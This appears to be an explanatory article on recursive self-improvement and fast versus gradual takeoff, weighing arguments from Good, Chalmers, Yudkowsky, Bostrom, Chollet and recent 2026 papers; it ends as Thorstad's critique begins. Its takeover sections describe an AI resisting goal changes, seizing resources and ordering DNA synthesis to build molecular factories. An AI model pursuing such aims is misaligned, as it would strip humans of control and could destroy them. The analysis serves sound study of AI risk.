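# Fast takeoff and recursive self-improvement: the argument, its assumed pace, and the criticism that it is a stereotyped story

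## The argument that AI will design better AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. If this makes AI capability grow at a rapidly increasing rate, the result is called an intelligence explosion. The literature usually describes the explosion as ending in superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether such an explosion is possible, how long it would take and what would happen to people afterwards. For most of that time, the debate had little connection to how people built AI. By 2026, the leading AI companies were openly discussing how much of the work of designing the next model the current one could do.

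### Good's argument

The standard statement of the idea comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He called it ultraintelligent; the current word is superintelligent. Written out as steps, his argument goes like this:

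1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual activities therefore surpasses every human at designing machines. Since the machine itself is the best that humans have managed, it can design something better than itself.
3. The machine it designs is in the same position, and so is the one after that.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the third step is only implicit in Good's best-known passage. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes it as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. Each system in the chain is a generation. Good came close to stating the chain elsewhere in his article, where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

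The conclusion does not follow from the three premises, even though each step looks convincing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. After fifty generations capability has risen nearly 120-fold, which deserves to be called an explosion. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), all three premises still hold, because every machine still designs a better one. But capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above that of the first machine, however many generations follow.

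So Good needs a fourth premise, which he passes over when he writes "unquestionably". The gains must not shrink from one generation to the next, or at least not so fast that they add up to very little, and the generations must not take longer and longer to arrive. The philosopher David Thorstad centres his criticism on this premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and asks why growth should stay rapid after that. It would have to stay rapid well beyond the human level, because advocates commonly have in mind a machine two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human. David Chalmers, one of the philosophers who take the argument most seriously, discusses the possibility of a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

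Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating trend to an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows that a steep curve alone is no evidence that the curve will stay steep, so the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts the fourth premise. It doesn't show that AI will level off too.

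Good took for granted that machines could design better machines. Some fifteen years earlier, in the late 1940s, John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, had treated this as an open question. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, recall his suggestion that there is a critical level of complexity. Machines below it can build only machines simpler than themselves, so the line degenerates, while machines above it can build more complex successors and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann did not define the threshold precisely, and there is still no agreed way to measure where a present-day AI stands in relation to one.

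### What the "self" refers to

The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own code, and researchers have designed such programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a mathematical construction published in 2007, can change any part of its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Working systems do not require such proof. The recent Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, rewrites the code that organises a language model's work and uses outside benchmarks to test whether a change has helped.

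Most of what a language model can do depends on an enormous collection of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on code that anyone could sensibly edit. No one knows how to make a model broadly more intelligent by finding and correcting the poor numbers. The main way to get a much better model is to train a new one. The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" therefore usually refers to a series of successive models, and the improvement occurs in the whole system of models, people and computers that produces them.

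Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly. His definition covers cases in which humans still do almost all the work as well as those in which AI does all of it, and it includes building an entirely new system as well as editing an old one. It also includes cases in which the gains only multiply the speed of progress by some factor or quickly fizzle out. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system must improve its own capacity to improve. They adopt a scale that ranks ordinary optimisation within a fixed method as the weak form, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

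The companies do not agree on a definition either. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that recursive self-improvement in the first sense had been going on for years, since developers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Whether it "has begun" therefore depends largely on the definition. By Ord's definition it plainly has, but the fourth premise could still be false, because his definition allows for gains that die away.

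### How developers make a new model

Good treated "design" as a single act, but designing a present-day AI model is one step in a longer process, and a cleverer designer could speed up some of the steps much more than others.

Researchers begin by choosing the model's architecture (the pattern of calculations it will carry out), the data it will learn from, and the procedure by which it will learn. They test these choices by training many small models, changing one thing at a time and keeping the changes that seem likely to work at full size. This takes ideas and programming skill, but also computers and time to run the experiments.

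The large training run follows. Many thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other material for weeks or months. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in the material, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Engineers watch for faults but have little design work left, and new ideas mostly have to wait for the next run.

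The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant or programmer. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers and having it attempt tasks that a program or a person can score, such as solving mathematical problems or writing software. The training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Finally, developers test the model's abilities and check for dangerous behaviour, and they use what they learn to design its successor.

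AI already contributes to several of these steps. Ord lists systems that have found better procedures for training neural networks, devised a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the calculation that takes up most of a model's computing), written code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve a model step by step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, adds that AI is plausibly already making and selecting training data for the next generation of models. When people speak of automating AI research, however, they usually mean an AI that would perform the whole sequence, from choosing the architecture to running the final tests.

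Models improve through more computing as well as better ideas. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of the past decade into three factors: each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these factors increase what they call effective compute roughly tenfold a year. An AI that took over design and experiments would directly improve the algorithms, but it would affect the other two factors only through chip factories and investors. Good's first premise is therefore true, but building an AI takes more than intellectual activity, and how much that matters is one of the main points of dispute about speed.

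### Three claims that often arrive together

The idea of rapid machine improvement has been tied to the idea of machine rule from the start. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. These ideas combine three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that AI improves AI, that the process is fast, and that it ends in conquest or extinction.

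AI can improve AI slowly. Thorstad calculates that machine intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Twenty years is short by historical standards, but long enough for governments to pass laws and for researchers to learn from several generations of mistakes.

How fast is fast? The discussion has mostly used the vocabulary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted the possibilities by the length of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets them out, his bands are:

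- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes to days

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. These categories differ in what people could do in response. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time to create new institutions, while one lasting a few hours would be over before most people had heard of it.

Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, call a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a five-year takeoff moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. This causes confusion, because two people who expect the same events can report opposite views on "fast takeoff". The word "singularity" is also ambiguous. Some authors use it loosely for any rapid takeoff, and others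 use it for growth to infinity in finite time. The latter is better called singular growth, and an intelligence explosion does not require it.

The step from speed to conquest needs premises of its own. Good expected an explosion and welcomed it: his article opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good did attach a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not argue that it would fail to be. (He was too hopeful about the date. On organism.earth's page of quotations from Good he judges it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.)

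Bostrom was far less hopeful, and his case depends on premises beyond the intelligence explosion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, lists them separately. One is that a superintelligence could bring the earth's resources, including people, under its control. Another is the orthogonality thesis, that a system's level of intelligence does not determine its final goals. A third is the instrumental convergence thesis, that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own continued operation. Someone could accept that takeoff would take only a week and still reject any of these premises.

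Ord gives several reasons why a faster takeoff would be more dangerous. AI could improve faster than safety research can keep up or society can react, bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that intermediate ones do, and a company a few months ahead of its rival could gain a very large lead in capability. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall but is not unambiguously safer, because highly capable AI would disrupt the economy and society long before superhuman AI arrived.

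Views on fast takeoff fall into roughly four groups. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that further improvement could be so easy for a machine near human level, and the machine could put so much of its own effort into it, that superintelligence would follow before society could respond. Gradualists, among them the economist Robin Hanson, expect progress to come from many contributors across the economy, with no single project suddenly outrunning the rest. Michael Wulfsohn objects that one scenario dominates the discussion, in which a superintelligence arrives suddenly and has complete power over humanity. He calls this the God scenario. Others ask how superintelligence would affect a society that it does not conquer. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, discusses the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, questions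 that people might have to settle far faster than their institutions were built to work.

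## The case for a fast takeoff

Good did not explain why the gains should hold up from one generation to the next, or say how long a generation would take. People who expect a fast takeoff have tried to fill both gaps. David Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that critics could see which one to deny. Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, and Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction.

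### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three of Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would each be a defeater. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still expect a takeoff that Bostrom would call slow.

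Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that engineers with foresight should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution did so without any. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Similarly, a more accurate brain emulation would only match the original brain more closely. Machine learning can be extended because developers can keep improving the learning procedure. Since today's models come from machine learning, the second premise looks more plausible than it did when Chalmers wrote.

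The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and is the best its designer could make, then according to the thesis it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. The thesis is the fourth premise that Good needed, because it rules out shrinking gains.

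The proportionality thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10 per cent are enough, even if progress then stops. The thesis implies an explosion but doesn't determine its speed, since 49 generations take about half a century at one a year and less than a year at one a week. On speed, Chalmers adds that machines beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain, which should make each later step quicker than the step from humans to the first such machine.

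An older argument predicts a fast takeoff from faster hardware alone. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would therefore grow without limit within four years, a pattern called singular growth. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees no sign that human thought is near the physical limits. Yudkowsky later abandoned the essay's estimate and came to expect more from better algorithms than from faster chips.

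Chalmers gives little support for proportionality itself. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and thinks a relatively small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. But Turing is a single case, picked for his success, and he built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers. The comparison also leaves open whether a further increase in ability would produce as large a gain. Chalmers himself raises a problem of measurement. On a logarithmic scale of intelligence the thesis can fail even though the machines are the same, so "10 per cent more intelligent" has to refer to a scale that people have some independent reason to accept.

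Chalmers suggests avoiding this problem by basing the argument on any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, instead of on intelligence. If programs that are good at programming can write programs that are better at it, that ability will explode. He considers it an open question whether other abilities would rise with it. An explosion in programming skill might also improve the ability to do science, but not the ability to win a war or make people happy.

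Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious technical obstacle to an explosion, but he thought it more likely that people or machines would prevent one by choosing not to proceed. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, and he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), he answered 26 contributions to a symposium on the article and said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

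### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the same issue as a question about investment. An AI can use its mental work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more mental work. Yudkowsky calls the amount it gains relative to the amount it puts in the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

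He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. It grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

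The arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction applies to any process that feeds on its own output, although Yudkowsky says an AI need not behave like a pile of uranium. The multiplication factor, k, determines whether the process grows, and the length of each cycle determines whether anyone has time to react.

If k is below 1 for AI, self-improvement fizzles out. On this view, exponentially more computing produces only linear gains in performance, so each round of reinvestment adds less than the last. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view that Yudkowsky attributes to Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the loop is short, the first AI to sustain its own improvement leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky holds this third view. He did not claim to know how long the climb to superintelligence would take, and wrote that it could be months or years,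 or days or seconds.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k is large comes from human evolution. Judging by the fossil record, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It also did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. This counts against theories in which each further step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware or design effort.

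A subtler argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is roughly 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If additional thinking were worth little to the animal, natural selection should now favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the immune system or the muscles. But hominid brains grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total (the Jevons paradox). Yudkowsky concludes that improved algorithms and larger brains each raised the value of the other.

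Yudkowsky then applies this result to an AI that redesigns itself. Natural selection is a crude process that acted on hominid brains from outside, and intelligence rose at least in step with the selection pressure. A self-improving AI uses its own intelligence to redesign itself, so the pressure grows as the AI improves. If steady pressure brought steady gains, growing pressure should bring accelerating gains. Yudkowsky therefore expects AIs either to get stuck without outside help, as he believed all the AIs of 2013 did, or to break through and improve faster and faster, with few in between.

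The fossil record is evidence against sharply diminishing returns between the ape brain and the human one, but it contains no minds above the human level, and Yudkowsky admits that it gives almost no numbers for the curve of returns. He also thinks that selection pressure on intelligence was probably increasing over the period. If so, gains that look steady may have required increasing pressure, which would be a sign of diminishing returns.

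Some of the human advantage may also be a one-time gain. People reached the moon with language, writing and large populations as well as better brains, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed this threshold, since they cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another, as machines could. He adds that the human mind is designed poorly enough to leave plenty of room for improvement; most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is good evidence that better minds are possible, but much weaker evidence that an AI would find them quickly.

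### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. The effort can come from the project's staff, from the rest of the world, which publishes research and makes chips, or from the system itself. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system becomes the main source of its own improvement.

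In this example with invented numbers, human researchers supply a constant 10 units of effort a year. The AI supplies effort equal to its own capability, which starts at 2. Recalcitrance is 2, so each unit of capability takes two units of effort. In the first year the humans and the AI supply 12 units, which raises capability by 6, to 8. In the second year they supply 18 units, which raises it to 17. The crossover has happened by the third year, when the AI supplies 17 of the 27 units. The table compares this project with one in which the AI does not help and one in which it helps but recalcitrance rises in step with capability.

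| Years elapsed | AI does not help, recalcitrance stays at 2 | AI helps, recalcitrance stays at 2 | AI helps, recalcitrance equals capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 17 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 17 | 30.5 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 22 | 50.8 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 27 | 81.1 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 32 | 126.7 | 17.4 |

With constant recalcitrance, the AI supplies more than nine-tenths of the effort after six years, and its capability grows by over 50 per cent a year. In the last column, the AI also supplies most of the effort from the third year on, but the annual gain shrinks towards one unit. So an AI can take over its own development without causing an explosion if the problem gets harder as fast as the AI gets better. If recalcitrance fell instead, growth would be faster than exponential, and capability could even become infinite in a finite time.

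This is why Bostrom spends so much effort on recalcitrance, which he thinks could be low around the human level for three reasons. First, a project might lack a single crucial insight, so that its system goes from mediocre to powerful when somebody finds it. Nobody can say in advance whether such an insight is missing. Second, an AI that learns to read with understanding could quickly absorb everything people have written. This reason has lost force, because language models have already trained on much of the internet without any such leap to superintelligence. Third, if the software arrives late, fast and plentiful computers will already be available to run it. This reason has held up better, since developers now own enough computers to run enormous numbers of copies of a human-level AI.

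### The advantages of digital minds

Much of the case for a fast takeoff depends on several advantages that an AI would have over a good human researcher, even if it were no smarter.

- Copying. A researcher takes decades to raise and educate, while developers can start another copy of a program whenever they have a computer free. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many copies one company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Models working on AI research tasks have used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives between 2 million and 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands.
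- Speed. A neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, as Yudkowsky notes, while a processor carries out billions of operations a second, one after another.
- Shared learning. A human expert has to teach each student separately. When developers improve a model, they can give the improvement to every copy at once.
- Editable code. Programmers can read a program, change it and test the change. Yudkowsky compares the brain to "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code", which surgeons can barely read, let alone edit.

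Editing helps less with today's models than Yudkowsky hoped in 2013, because their abilities come mostly from training rather than code. The count of copies assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that researchers may duplicate one another's work, and even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

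### From explosion to takeover

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue that an intelligence explosion would end in an AI takeover. This is a separate argument, with premises about the lead over competitors, the AI's goals, the time available to correct it, and its physical power.

Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to gain control of the world. Suppose that one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival enters it while the leader is still near the start, and ideas have time to leak from one to the other. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes almost six months before the rival begins.

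The outcome then depends on the goals of the leading system. If the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are right, that system could have almost any goal and would still have reason to acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. Yudkowsky adds a thesis about the complexity of value, arguing that human values are too detailed for any simple instruction, such as "make humans happy", to capture. Designers who aim at good goals could therefore easily miss. An AI with slightly wrong goals would have as much reason as any other to acquire matter and energy, and it could destroy people without hating them, to use the material they are made of.

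People usually correct a faulty machine after they notice the fault. They could not do this with an AI that improves much faster than they can react, so Yudkowsky expects that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the final outcome.

The AI also needs a way to turn intelligence into physical power. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. After that it no longer depends on human industry. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but this did not lead to molecular factories. AlphaFold was not designed to build any, so this does not refute the scenario, but evidently much work remained after the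 step Yudkowsky used as his milestone.

An explosion need not end this way. Several projects could enter takeoff together, or the leading system could have the goals that its makers intended. Chalmers leaves open which abilities rise together, and a machine that is brilliant at designing AI would also need to be good at strategy, persuasion and practical engineering to bring about that outcome. Yudkowsky writes that a hard takeoff is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, and that designers should be able, in principle and with difficulty, to give an AI good preferences that stay stable as it improves. He thinks larger returns mean that more depends on what people do beforehand.

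In another version of the argument, people, rather than an AI, take power. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Within a country, automating the work of government could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. This version does not need the premises about an AI's goals, but it still requires that the lead become large and that nobody else catch up in time.

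### Who holds the view in 2026

Chan and colleagues published the most prominent recent statement of this case in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the field's most honoured researchers, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, while producing better chips usually means waiting years for factories.

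Their calculation starts from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly additional labour speeds up progress, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is the optimisation power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance. Chan and colleagues then suppose that AI does all the research and that E grows in proportion to A, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Proportional growth is easy to justify if better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, because a company can run twice as many when each costs half as much. If better software means more capable models, Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable".

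Under these assumptions, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently whenever the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 using historical data from three subfields of AI research. With the averages behind those estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

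This illustrates what one set of estimates would imply, and the estimates are weak. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval for r extends below 1, where progress would fade. The historical data come from years in which computing power was also growing fast, so some of what looks like a return to research may be a return to computing. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, although the paper predicts that extra researchers will duplicate each other's efforts. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months instead of 17. Even a reliable value of r would therefore show only whether progress accelerates, not how fast.

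The equation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. The paper discusses all of these and describes the evidence as preliminary and mixed. On computing, it reports that the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion if research experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It finds a "coherent pathway" to an explosion but gives no probability, and it says that productivity gains inside AI companies have not yet reached the level needed to start one. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a news report for Axios, the paper's position is that an explosion is "far from certain". The paper still calls on governments to prepare now, because the stakes are high and there may be little time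 to act once an explosion has begun.

Some of the signatories have been cautious about dates. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Hinton as saying that the gap between the best AI and Albert Einstein would close, "maybe not in the next few years" but within about twenty. But according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI builders said in August that the singularity, meaning the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, had already arrived. Machines could also begin doing this in a slow takeoff.

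Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries mainly about the difference in speed between AI and government. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. His concern about government doesn't depend on a takeoff of days or weeks, since even a few years would be fast for a legislature.

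People don't have to believe in fast takeoff to fear losing control of AI, either. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

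## The case for gradual improvement

Most critics of fast takeoff accept that AI can help to build better AI. They doubt that the gains would keep coming as quickly as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, or that one project would keep them all. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, went further in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and problems to work on as well as a brain, so if a designer improves only the brain, one of the other factors soon limits the gains.

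Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence, like an octopus's, is specialized for the life of its species.

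Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to problems that hardly ever occur in the real world. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule starts with no information about the coin, yet it soon predicts almost as well as someone who knew the coin's bias from the start. But it can't detect that heads and tails are simply alternating, as a person would. In any world that contains patterns, a person is therefore a more general predictor than the rule, and something else could be more general than a person. This seems a good answer to the theorem, though Chollet had other arguments.

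One argument for gradual improvement was that children who grow up outside human society never develop normal human abilities. Another was that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its problems, so a superhuman brain in an ordinary human situation would probably achieve little more than a clever person does. Yudkowsky thought the small differences between people were far too little evidence for this conclusion. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show whether humans can reach the moon.

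He also pointed out that a mind can need some experience but not much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, studied no human games, yet after three days of playing against itself, it was far better than any human player.

However, Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky because the program has the complete rules, can play enormous numbers of games inside a computer, and each game ends with a clear result. AI research has no complete rulebook, and a single full-scale trial can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can sometimes learn without human teachers, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could learn to do research this way.

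Chollet also argued that no single person can build an AI. It takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and millions of specialists, and he expected that no single AI would be able to design a better one either. Yudkowsky replied by citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. People pool their thinking badly because speech is slow, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine should have the same difficulty. But one person can do all the thinking a chess game requires, whereas a new AI model also needs chip factories and power stations.

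Chollet has since put more weight on bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast Clips interview clip *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

### Steady progress from growing effort

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, used science as his main example of a self-improving system that doesn't explode. He estimated that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years between 1500 and 1900, then grew roughly tenfold every fifty years during the twentieth century. Their computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He argued that more scientists and better tools had only made up for the growing difficulty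 of making important discoveries.

Chollet illustrated this with a simulation. He gave a new field 100 possible discoveries and assigned each a random value and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers then arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the most valuable discoveries they could make within that limit. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but his figures don't fit one, since a constant ratio would leave the third researcher with about 120. The simulation illustrates how early researchers take the easy discoveries, but it gives little reason to believe that the value of later contributions must fall at any particular rate.

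He then imagined an AI that rewrites itself after each discovery. Each discovery helps it make the next one sooner but is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so their total value can never pass a certain ceiling, as in the example of Good's machines whose gains halve with each generation. Progress slows towards zero unless somebody keeps supplying exponentially more computing power.

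The ceiling could still be far above human intelligence. Chollet allowed that progress might be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries were available. This is a large concession, because people living through that period would still experience an explosion, even if it eventually stopped.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies, without offering much evidence. He answered more convincingly Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, pointing out that the world economy has done so for a long time. Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold,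 because the researchers would have to wait for experiments, but they would still do ten years' work in about ten weeks.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth premise, none of which requires a theory of intelligence. He presents them as grounds for scepticism, not proof that an explosion is impossible.

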